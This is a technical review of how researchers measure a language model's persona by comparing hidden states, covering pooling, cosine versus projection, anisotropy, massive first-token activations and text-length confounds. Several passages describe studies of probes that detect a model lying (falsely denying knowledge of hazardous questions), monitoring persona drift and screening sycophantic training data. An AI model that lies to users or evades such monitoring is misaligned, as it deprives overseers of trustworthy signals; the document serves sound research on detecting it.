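# Measuring persona and model identity by similarity of hidden states: surface confounds and how to correct for them

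## What is compared when hidden states are compared

The text a large language model writes usually expresses some character, such as a patient helper, a pirate or a sour financial adviser. Researchers call this character the model's persona. A model first learns only to predict text. Developers then shape it in a stage called post-training, which gives it a default persona, the helpful assistant. Developers test and release the assistant, so it matters for safety whether the model stays in that persona. It also matters whether a persona written by a user holds steady, and whether two models that behave alike are also alike internally.

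One way to assess a model's persona is to read what the model writes. A growing body of work instead compares the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes while it processes text. This takes almost no extra computation and may catch something that leaves no trace in the transcript, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues point out in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of lie detection. But the numbers also vary with the text's length, vocabulary and layout, and with the overall size of the vectors, none of which is persona.

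### From a text to one vector

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. That vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step processes the result at each token separately (Beckmann and Butlin, *Where is the Mind?*, 2026). All layers read from and write to the same running vector, called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation in this report. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the hidden state at the word "ship" depends on the whole passage before it, including any instruction to talk like a pirate.

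A text therefore yields a great many hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers, so a document of 1,600 tokens produces more than 50,000 vectors. To compare two documents, a researcher picks a layer and reduces the hidden states there to one vector, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages over all $T$ tokens:

$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_\ell[t]$$

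Last-token pooling keeps only $h_\ell[T]$, because the final token's hidden state can incorporate information from all the earlier tokens. Researchers who average hidden states instead must choose which tokens to include. Some use the entire document, while others use only the model's reply.

### Cosine, distance and projection

The norm of a vector, written $\|a\|$, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product $a \cdot b$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Three measures build on these quantities.

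$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} \qquad \text{dist}(a,b)=\|a-b\| \qquad \text{proj}_v(a)=\frac{a\cdot v}{\|v\|}=\|a\|\cos(a,v)$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, and cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors' tips. Projecting $a$ onto a direction $v$ means dropping a perpendicular from the tip of $a$ to the line along $v$. The position of the resulting point along that line is the norm of $a$ times the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $v$.

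The measures can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ represents "pirate", and two replies have the vectors $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (2, 0)$. Reply $a$ is more pirate-like by projection onto $v$ (3 versus 2), but $b$ is more pirate-like by cosine with $v$ (1 versus 0.6). Doubling $a$ to $(6, 8)$ doubles its projection to 6 and leaves its cosine with $v$ at 0.6. The doubled vector has a cosine of 1 with $a$, the same as an identical vector would, yet its Euclidean distance from $a$ is 5, which is greater than the distance between $a$ and $b$ (about 4.1).

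Neither ranking is a mistake. Cosine loses some information if a model expresses a trait more strongly by moving further along a direction, while projection is affected by changes in the norm even when they are unrelated to the trait. Al Zami and colleagues score a reply by plain projection, whereas *SV-Detect* (2026), a method for recognising machine-written text, divides the dot product by the norm of the pooled activation. A score from one method is a poor guide to what the other would give.

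### Three measurements and the claims that rest on them

The simplest design measures the distance between texts or personas in one model's hidden states. The researcher runs several texts through the model, pools the hidden states for each text, and checks whether texts that describe the same character lie closer together than texts that describe different ones. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) did this with paraphrases of an agent's identity document, the text meant to tell a model who it is across sessions. The claim at stake is that an agent has a stable identity, meaning that the model's hidden states stay in the same region when the document is reworded.

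A different design projects hidden states onto a persona direction. To build one, researchers prompt a model to play characters with a trait and characters without it, average the activations over each set of replies, and subtract. Al Zami and colleagues first compute a mean activation for each role. They then average these role vectors over a group of deceptive roles, which gives $m_{\text{lie}}$, and over a group of honest ones, which gives $m_{\text{honest}}$. The direction $d$ and the score of a pooled reply $z$ are

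$$d = m_{\text{lie}} - m_{\text{honest}} \qquad \text{score}(z) = \text{proj}_d(z) = \frac{z\cdot d}{\|d\|}$$

This kind of comparison is usually used to support claims about drift. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an Assistant Axis, a direction that runs from other characters towards the default assistant. It says that by monitoring activity along this axis, it can detect when models "begin to drift away from the Assistant". A direction of this kind contains whatever distinguished the two sets of replies used to build it, intended or not. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) makes this point about its own risk-taking direction, which it built from 120 generated replies per model. The direction depends on the text the model happened to write under each prompt as well as on the prompts themselves, because the average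 is taken over that text.

The remaining design compares two models given the same inputs. Researchers use it to support claims that one model derives from the other or that the two are equivalent. Such claims affect whether a safety evaluation of one model can stand in for an evaluation of the other. Models trained separately have no common coordinates (the seventeenth number in one model's vector does not correspond to the seventeenth in the other's), so researchers often compare how each model's vectors for a set of inputs are arranged relative to one another, using scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA).

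Using the same inputs matters when comparing two models, because a difference in text can look like a difference between the models. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared a base model, which has had no post-training, with its post-trained version. They grouped hidden states by properties such as how uncertain the model was about the next token, averaged each group, and compared the averages across the two models. After centring, cosine similarity was near zero at all 80 layers, and CKA was a modest 0.2 to 0.5. But the base model had been reading web pages and the post-trained model its own chat replies. They then ran a control with one model and one chat format, changing only whether the assistant's turns were the model's own or another model's. The two sets of averages were nearly as far apart as before, so changing the text alone reproduced most of the apparent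 distance between the models.

### How text comes between persona and score

A small causal sketch covers all of these cases:

$$\text{persona} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{hidden state} \rightarrow \text{score}, \qquad \text{other causes} \rightarrow \text{text}$$

A persona affects the hidden state by changing the text, but the text also depends on the question, the user's tone, any word limit, the template and the habits of whoever wrote the document. A surface confound is a property of the text, such as length, vocabulary or format, that differs between two conditions and would change the score even if the persona were the same. For example, if every pirate prompt in a study also asks for a poem, a score meant to measure the pirate persona may instead measure whether the text is a poem.

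The sketch leaves out a path from persona to hidden state that bypasses the visible reply. Attention can carry information from a system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) into the hidden states of a reply, even when the reply's words are unchanged. Training can have a similar effect through the weights. Most people have this path in mind when they speak of the character "inside" the model.

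There are then two things a score might report: what text the model is reading, and what character its prompt or training has set it to play. They are hard to pull apart, partly because a hidden state carries no label saying who wrote the token. Beckmann and Butlin note that when a model processes an existing transcript again, it recreates essentially the same activations it had when it generated that transcript. A different model can come close as well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the role-play replies that the post-trained version had written, and the two models' vectors for the same role had a cosine above 0.99. The base model had written none of those replies. Lu and colleagues take the match in the main axes of variation as a sign that models inherit them from pre-training, which is plausible: to predict a pirate's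 next word, a model has to represent a pirate. It also means that a role vector can be almost entirely a record of the text. (Some of the closeness may be cheaper still, since a model's hidden states tend to share a common component whatever the text.)

The sharpest test compares replies with identical wording. Al Zami and colleagues studied a set of lies in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the activations, reached 0.916 because 125 of the 139 lies were denials. They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, every persona direction at the model's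 middle layer scored within the range that random directions reach. For this kind of lie, the directions were mostly tracking wording, although on Mistral one persona direction did beat the random range.

The same ambiguity affects studies that screen training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) passed two kinds of false training text through a base model and projected the resulting hidden states onto eight persona directions. Text generated by prompting a model to assert a false claim and never qualify it projected higher on sycophancy than the other kind for all seven claims tested. The paper cautions that the detector may be picking up this compliant framing rather than the misalignment that training on the text would produce. The base model had not yet been trained on either kind of text, so the projections could only reflect the text itself.

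Al Zami and colleagues use the base model more deliberately, as a control. When a fine-tuned model lies, they also run its transcripts through the model it was tuned from. If a detector separates lies from honest answers only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to that model's state. If it works equally well on both models' activations, the words in the transcripts are enough to separate the two kinds of answer.

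The question about character is still meaningful. G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models predict much more confidently when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, especially in the assistant's turn. The base model they tested showed no such gap. The predictions therefore do reflect something about being in the role, although the model's own wording triggers the effect. Hidden states can also contain information about a persona that doesn't govern the output. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's hidden states whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help, and these predictions were right more often than the model's replies gave what was called for.

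### Why controlling for the surface can remove the persona

Equalising length and vocabulary and seeing what remains is often the right correction. But a persona legitimately changes both, so equalising them can remove part of the persona, such as a sea captain's terseness when his answers are made as long as a chatty tour guide's.

Several studies show that personas alter text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 43 personas was behind a post from its text alone, and it was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), a study of replies to hate speech, every model tested wrote shorter replies without a persona prompt. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas widened vocabulary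 and made reply lengths more uniform. The pattern varies with the setting. In life stories that GPT-4.1 wrote from personality profiles, *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) found almost no relation between personality and word count or sentence length, but variety of vocabulary did correlate with openness (r = 0.355). Matching these stories on vocabulary would therefore remove some of the variation related to personality, while matching them on length would remove almost none.

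Statisticians call a variable on the path from cause to effect a mediator, and the damage from adjusting for one over-control bias. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) puts the consequence simply: the estimate then captures only the part of the effect that does not pass through the mediator. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, show how large that part can be. They gave models the same tasks with and without a professional role and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5. These are scores of behaviour, not of hidden states, but the arithmetic carries over. For the Qwen models, whose replies lengthened most:

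| Graded quality | Effect of persona, unadjusted | Pairs of similar length only | Adjusted for length by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Procedural completeness | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 (not significant) |

Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator, because the persona itself caused the longer replies. The part of the effect on expert depth that comes through length is therefore not an artefact, and someone who uses the prompt will get the whole +0.965. The smaller figure, +0.357, is the relevant one for whether the persona adds expertise beyond making replies longer.

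Research on the causal effects of language has terms for this choice. *Text-Transport* (2023) estimates the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Optimistic writing, for example, tends to contain more positive emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) estimates the effect of the attribute alone, with the rest of the language held to a chosen distribution. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) notes that assigning a label to a text may also change its other attributes, so the label's effect is not the isolated effect. A persona prompt is such a label, so comparing replies with and without it gives a natural effect. Claims about a character inside the model usually need something closer to an isolated effect.

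Sometimes an estimate is biased whether or not a variable is adjusted for. In an example from *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (2021), omitting the variable leaves confounding, while adjusting for it causes over-control bias exactly as large as the effect, so the adjusted estimate shows no effect. The paper proposes estimating both biases and accepting the smaller one.

When hidden states are compared, the right way to handle surface features such as length depends largely on who chose the words. If people wrote the documents, length is mostly the writer's choice, and matching on it loses little information. If a model wrote replies under different personas, the persona accounts for some of the length, so it is safer to report the similarity score both with and without adjusting for length. Giving every persona the same questions ensures that differences in length do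 not come from the questions. In a live conversation, the user's request and the model's character both shape each reply, and the transcript does not record how much each contributed. When two models read identical inputs, surface features cannot differ between the models, but the inputs still vary in length and topic. If both models respond to that variation, even unrelated models will look alike.

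## Extracting the vector: shared direction, dominant dimensions and first tokens

A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two persona vectors means little without a baseline from unrelated texts in the same model, and in many models that baseline is also around 0.9. Much of the similarity comes from a direction that all of a model's hidden states share. A few dimensions with unusually large values can add to it, and so can a single token at the start of the text, depending on how the researcher extracts the vector.

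### Why unrelated texts score high

Hidden states tend to point in similar directions regardless of the text, which is called anisotropy. If they pointed evenly in every direction, the cosine between two random ones would average about 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, first measured anisotropy in language models by sampling a thousand words from different sentences and averaging the cosines between their hidden states at each layer. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer.

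Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between random words from other scores as a baseline. In Ethayarajh's example, the occurrences of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. This means the word's vector hardly changes with context if random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than random words are.

Hidden states also point in similar directions in newer models. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) averaged the hidden states over each of several thousand programs and measured the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs. Even at the layer where each model's hidden states were most evenly spread, the average cosine was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. At the layers where they were least evenly spread, all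 three models reached 0.95 or more.

Diera and colleagues also report a mean-norm ratio, which compares the norm of the average vector with the average norm:

$$\text{MNR}=\frac{\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i h_i\right\|}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|h_i\|}$$

Vectors that point in different directions cancel when averaged, which makes the ratio small. When all $M$ vectors have the same norm, the ratio and the random-pair cosine carry the same information. Writing $u_i$ for $h_i$ scaled to norm 1, the average cosine over all pairs is

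$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} u_i\cdot u_j=\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2=\text{MNR}^2$$

The lowest ratio for CodeLlama was 0.85, which squares to 0.72, close to the measured 0.74. The squared ratio is also the share of the vectors' squared length that comes from their common mean. So at CodeLlama's best layer, only about a quarter of the squared length can distinguish one program from another.

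The average cosine between hidden states varies too much to borrow a value from another study. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last-token hidden states of different prompts and found an average of about 0.2 in its Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia, at nearly all layers. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) also used the last token, but on short benchmark sentences, and found 0.47 for Mistral 7B and 0.58 for a small Pythia model.

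### What causes the shared direction

An older explanation of anisotropy is that training keeps pushing the vectors of very rare tokens in one consistent direction, and the rest of the space drifts with them. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which should largely escape the problem. These models were also anisotropic, and the ones that worked only with characters or bytes seemed to be more so. Every layer of every speech model tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2.

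Godey and colleagues suspect the attention step instead. To concentrate on one token, attention needs large dot products between the vectors it compares, and these are easier to get if the vectors have drifted along a common line. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the drift did grow as attention became more concentrated, but this doesn't show which caused which, and they could track the drift in only one kind of model. Some attention-based vision models were close to isotropic, so attention doesn't always produce the effect.

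Anisotropy does not require attention either. ELMo, one of the models in Ethayarajh's study, is a recurrent network without self-attention, and all its layers above the input were anisotropic. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba-130M, another recurrent model, where the internal states of unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. A classifier trained on those states to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences.

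Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that training updates fall disproportionately along a few directions that the model's activations already occupy, which would strengthen those directions further. They also review arguments that anisotropy is not a defect, because a model that sorts its inputs into clusters cannot also spread them evenly, and using few directions may help it generalise.

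That may well be right, but it makes little difference when measuring personas, because a shared direction that is useful to the model still raises the cosine similarity between a pirate persona and a tax adviser persona.

### When a few dimensions decide the score

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension $i$ of the vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged each dimension's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest contribution from any dimension was 3%.

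A large contribution from one dimension can be harmless. Suppose every text has the value 10 in one dimension, and the remaining dimensions, which hold the content, form a vector of norm 1. Two texts with opposite content then have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98, and two with identical content have a cosine of 1. The scores are close together but still in the right order. If the large value is instead 10 in one text and 2 in another, the two texts score only 0.93 even with identical content, which is below the 0.98 for opposite content.

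Timkey and van Schijndel found that dominant dimensions distort cosine similarity in real models. They removed these dimensions and measured how well the new cosines predicted the original ones. After they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained under 5% of the variance in the originals. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 23%. Rankings of texts by similarity in these layers therefore depended mostly on one to three dimensions.

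The dominant dimensions had a large effect on similarity but little effect on the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these dimensions to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed. The mismatch was milder in BERT. The values in these dimensions depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input.

Recent decoders, the type of model behind chatbots, are usually less lopsided than this. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracted the mean from the hidden states and found that the largest dimension held about 9% of the remaining variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. Parupudi's figures for pooled sentences show that a high random-pair cosine and a dominant dimension are separate problems:

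| Model | Random-pair cosine | Variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |

Random pairs of sentences have higher cosine similarity in E5-large, a model trained to compare texts, than in Qwen2.5-7B. Cosine still worked about as well as any of the 18 alternatives Parupudi tried on models like E5-large, because this baseline similarity is nearly the same for all pairs. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best alternative agreed better with the benchmarks' similarity labels than cosine did. Across 19 models, the last column of the table predicted how much the alternatives improved on cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86, better than the random-pair cosine did.

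Dominant dimensions do affect behaviour in most recent decoders, at least in the last layer, contrary to the earlier finding that they hardly matter. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found between 4 and 38 dimensions in each of eight models that had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 passages. Setting them to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia 12B. It made almost no difference in Gemma 9B and OPT 13B.

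In most of the models, these dimensions promote common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 extreme dimensions of Pythia 12B, the model predicted 195 distinct tokens across all the passages, most often "the", compared with 7,504 for the full model. Promoting common words has little to do with character, so two persona vectors from the last layer may look alike partly because both texts were about to continue with a common word. Most of these dimensions were not extreme in earlier layers.

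### The first token's giant vector

Other extreme values occur only at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined every entry of every hidden state at one layer of Llama 2 7B. The median entry had a magnitude of about 0.2, but four entries ranged from 477 to 2,622. These four were in two of the 4,096 dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

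In Llama 2 13B, only the first token has these very large values, called massive activations. Its two massive activations alone give it a norm of about 1,500. A token whose 5,120 entries all had the median magnitude, 0.4, would have a norm of about 29.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise. In one or two early layers, the step that processes each token separately produces a huge output for the first token. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the values then persist through the middle of the model, until late layers add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. Counted in layers, they appear and disappear as follows:

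| Model | Layers in total | Appear at layer | Cancelled at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The first token's norm is therefore largest in the middle layers, where researchers often look for personas. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured this norm in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems and found that it jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In Llama 3 8B, the jump happens in the first layer, and the paper's figures show the first token's norm at between 100 and 1,000 times that of the other tokens.

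The giant vector contains almost no information about the text. Many models place a special start token before every input. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the start token's hidden state is exactly the same for every text. Qwen3-4B has no start token, so its first token is an ordinary piece of the input. Even so, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after layer 7 this token's vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs and stays nearly constant from layer to layer.

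The model still needs its massive activations. Attention weights must sum to one, and in many cases most of the weight goes to the tokens with these activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four giant values in Llama 2 7B to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values did not change accuracy. The trained model relies on them as constants, so it is better to leave them in the model and exclude them from the measurement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that models trained with a different normalisation design can do without them, so future models may not have the problem.

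*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) seems to conflict with these findings. It reports peak values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. This may be because the study sampled words in sentences, which would exclude a spike on Llama's start token but include one on the first word in Qwen. If so, the same extraction code can include the giant vector in one model and miss it in another.

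### Why cosine does not cancel the norm

Cosine ignores the norms of the two pooled vectors, but with mean pooling the norms of the individual tokens have already affected their directions. Write each token's hidden state as its norm times a vector $u_t$ of norm 1:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t\|\,u_t$$

Each token's hidden state contributes to the direction of the average $\bar h$ in proportion to its norm. Cosine similarity removes the norm of $\bar h$ but cannot undo this weighting.

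An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Let the first token have norm 500 and point along $e$, a direction of norm 1 that is the same for every text. Let the other tokens have a mean $m$, also of norm 1, at right angles to $e$, which represents the content. A text of $T$ tokens then has the pooled vector

$$\bar h=\frac{500\,e+(T-1)\,m}{T}$$

Take the same content at 20 tokens and at 1,000 tokens. Up to scale, the pooled vectors are $(500, 19)$ and $(500, 999)$, and their cosine is

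$$\frac{500\cdot 500+19\cdot 999}{\sqrt{500^2+19^2}\,\sqrt{500^2+999^2}}\approx 0.48$$

For two unrelated texts of 20 tokens, whose content vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine is $500^2/(500^2+19^2)$, or about 0.999. Leaving the first token out of the average repairs both scores:

| Texts compared | First token kept | First token dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, 20 and 1,000 tokens | 0.48 | 1 |
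| Unrelated, 20 tokens each | 0.999 | 0 |
| Unrelated, 1,000 tokens each | 0.20 | 0 |

With the first token kept, a researcher would conclude that short persona descriptions are all alike and that long ones differ. (Length also affects an average in other ways, which dropping the first token does not fix.)

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this dominance. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of the rest. A single direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared norm of a text's hidden states. If the first token's norm is 100 times that of each other token, this lower bound is 91% even in a text of 1,000 tokens.

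The first token can also distort persona directions. Suppose a researcher averages over whole sequences, including the first token, and the pirate texts are 100 tokens long while the ordinary ones are 200. The first token contributes $500/100=5$ along $e$ to the pirate average and $500/200=2.5$ to the other. Subtracting the averages leaves 2.5 along $e$, whereas two content vectors of norm 1 can differ by at most 2, so the resulting "pirate direction" would mostly measure how short a text is.

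Dropping the first token isn't always enough. In Llama 2 7B, the second-largest massive activation was about 60% of the largest. If each of the 20-token texts still contains a full stop with norm 300 along $e$, two unrelated texts still score 0.996.

### Choices at extraction

No layer is free of these problems. The middle layers contain the giant first-token vector, and the last layer often has dimensions devoted to common words. One reason to prefer the middle layers is that the first-token problem is much easier to remove, since it usually involves a few identifiable tokens. It is safer to choose the layer using separate texts than to pick the one where the personas differ most. It is also safer to show results for the neighbouring layers. Layer numbers need a definition because some software counts the input vectors as layer 0 and some does not.

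The first token should stay in the input but be left out of the average. Deleting it from the input doesn't help, because the next token then comes first and may have the giant vector instead. Batching software often pads shorter texts, sometimes on the left, so the first position in the array may not hold the first real token. Printing the norms of the remaining tokens is the simplest way to check for other massive activations. Mistral 7B, for example, can have them at commas, line breaks and words such as "and". A rule fixed in advance, such as excluding any token with more than ten times the median norm, handles these without a list for each model.

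Last-token pooling avoids the first token but makes the score depend on how the text ends. A text that ends in a full stop and one that ends in a noun differ for that reason alone, so all texts should end with the same token. Mean pooling depends less on any one token once tokens with very large norms are excluded. Scaling every token's vector to norm 1 before averaging cuts the first token's weight to $1/T$ in a text of $T$ tokens, but it also discards any information in the norms of ordinary tokens.

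**Chat template.** Chat models expect special markers around each turn, and because these are the same in every text, including them in an average makes all texts look more alike. The markers can also include the first token and the line breaks that carry massive activations. If the system prompt describes the persona, averaging over that prompt compares the instructions rather than the character they produce. For most persona questions, it makes sense to keep the template identical across conditions and average only over the words of the reply.

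**Diagnostics.** Every similarity should be reported with the average cosine of random pairs from the same model and layer, using the same token selection and pooling. The mean-norm ratio takes little extra computation and can be reported too. The share of variance in the largest dimension shows whether cosine can rank the texts sensibly. Parupudi counts a model as anisotropic when this share is above 1%. A common remedy is to standardise each dimension before comparing. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the mean before computing any of their metrics, and found that leaving out the oversized dimensions improved their predictions further.

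The ratio of the largest token norm to the median shows whether the average still includes any giant vectors, and computing the main result with and without those tokens shows how much it depends on them. The random pairs used as a baseline should have the same format and roughly the same length as the persona texts, because the similarity of short encyclopaedia sentences is a poor guide to the similarity of two unrelated 1,600-token persona documents.

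## Controlling for text length

Dropping the first token removes one way that length affects a pooled vector. Length still has an effect because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. Two long texts therefore tend to score as more alike than two short ones, even when all four are unrelated.

Personas differ greatly in how much they write. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) followed thirteen AI agents whose average reply ranged from 9 words to 261. Almost all of that range came from edits to the file that describes each agent's personality. The tersest agent's pooled vector would therefore average over far fewer tokens than the wordiest agent's.

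### The length formula

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the effect from a simple model of hidden states. Each token's hidden state is a vector $\mu$ that all texts share, plus noise that is independent from token to token:

$$h_i=\mu+e_i$$

Noise here means everything specific to a token, including the token's meaning. The shared energy is $S = \|\mu\|^2$, and the noise energy $N$ is the average of $\|e_i\|^2$. Averaging $m$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged, but independent noise partly cancels, so the remaining noise has a squared norm of about $N/m$. The pooled vector therefore has a squared norm of about $S+N/m$.

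Now take a second, unrelated text of $n$ tokens. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors lie nearly at right angles to $\mu$ and to each other, so the dot product of the two pooled vectors is about $S$. Dividing by the two norms gives

$$\cos\approx\frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+N/m)(S+N/n)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/m)(1+r/n)}},\qquad r=\frac{N}{S}$$

The content of the texts appears nowhere in this formula. The cosine rises whenever either text gets longer.

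Mitra and Kumar checked the formula on random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a shared vector of norm 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The noise energy is then 4,096 and the shared energy 100, so $r=40.96$. The scores look very different when the noise is weak, as with $r=0.1$:

| Lengths in tokens | Expected cosine, $r=40.96$ | Expected cosine, $r=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
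| 100 and 100 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| 100 and 30 | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.42 | 0.997 |

A study needs to record both text lengths, because their ratio, which Mitra and Kumar use as their main predictor, does not determine the expected cosine. With $r=40.96$, the expected cosine is 0.55 for texts of 30 and 100 tokens but 0.79 for texts of 100 and 333 tokens, although the ratio is the same. As printed, the simulation pairs texts of 100 tokens with texts of 100 to 333, so its most unequal pairs should score highest.

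### Where length matters most

Two single tokens have an expected cosine of $1/(1+r)$, which is 0.02 for $r=40.96$ and 0.91 for $r=0.1$, so the two values of $r$ describe very different models. Mitra and Kumar's derivation assumes that the shared vector is much longer than the noise, which makes $r$ far smaller than 1 and the space strongly anisotropic. Their simulation instead uses a shared vector of norm 10 and noise of norm about 64. It therefore shows a large length effect in a nearly isotropic space, although the paper is about anisotropic spaces.

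They also conclude that the effect grows in proportion to anisotropy, and they use $r$ as the measure of anisotropy. But a larger $r$ means a weaker shared direction, so it means less anisotropy. Nor does the effect keep growing with $r$. For two texts of equal length $n$, the expected cosine is $C=n/(n+r)$, and its response to a proportional change in length is

$$\frac{dC}{d\ln n}=\frac{nr}{(n+r)^2}=C(1-C)$$

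This peaks where $r=n$ and the cosine is 0.5. On either side it falls away:

| $r$ | Two single tokens | Two 30-token texts | Two 100-token texts | Difference due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.968 | 0.990 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.159 |
| 40.96 | 0.02 | 0.423 | 0.709 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.231 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.062 |

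Text length has little effect on the score when the shared direction is very strong, because every pair scores near 1, or when it is almost absent, because every pair scores near 0. Mitra and Kumar note that random tokens in modern models often have a cosine above 0.5. A cosine above 0.5 means that $r$ is below 1, and the formula then predicts that scores for texts of 30 and 100 tokens differ by about 0.02 or less.

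A difference of 0.02 can still be a serious problem because the differences between personas are also small in such a space. Comparing the two requires a term in the model for each text's overall topic.

### Tokens in one text are not independent

Independence is the formula's weakest assumption. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tried to reconstruct each token's hidden state from those of the tokens before it. In the two models they studied, 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance. (In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture about 12%.)

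Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the correlation between hidden states directly, as the average dot product of centred and rescaled states a given number of tokens apart. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation decays slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers. They attribute this to abstract features that the model keeps encoding over long stretches of text. When they removed such features from the activations, the correlation weakened.

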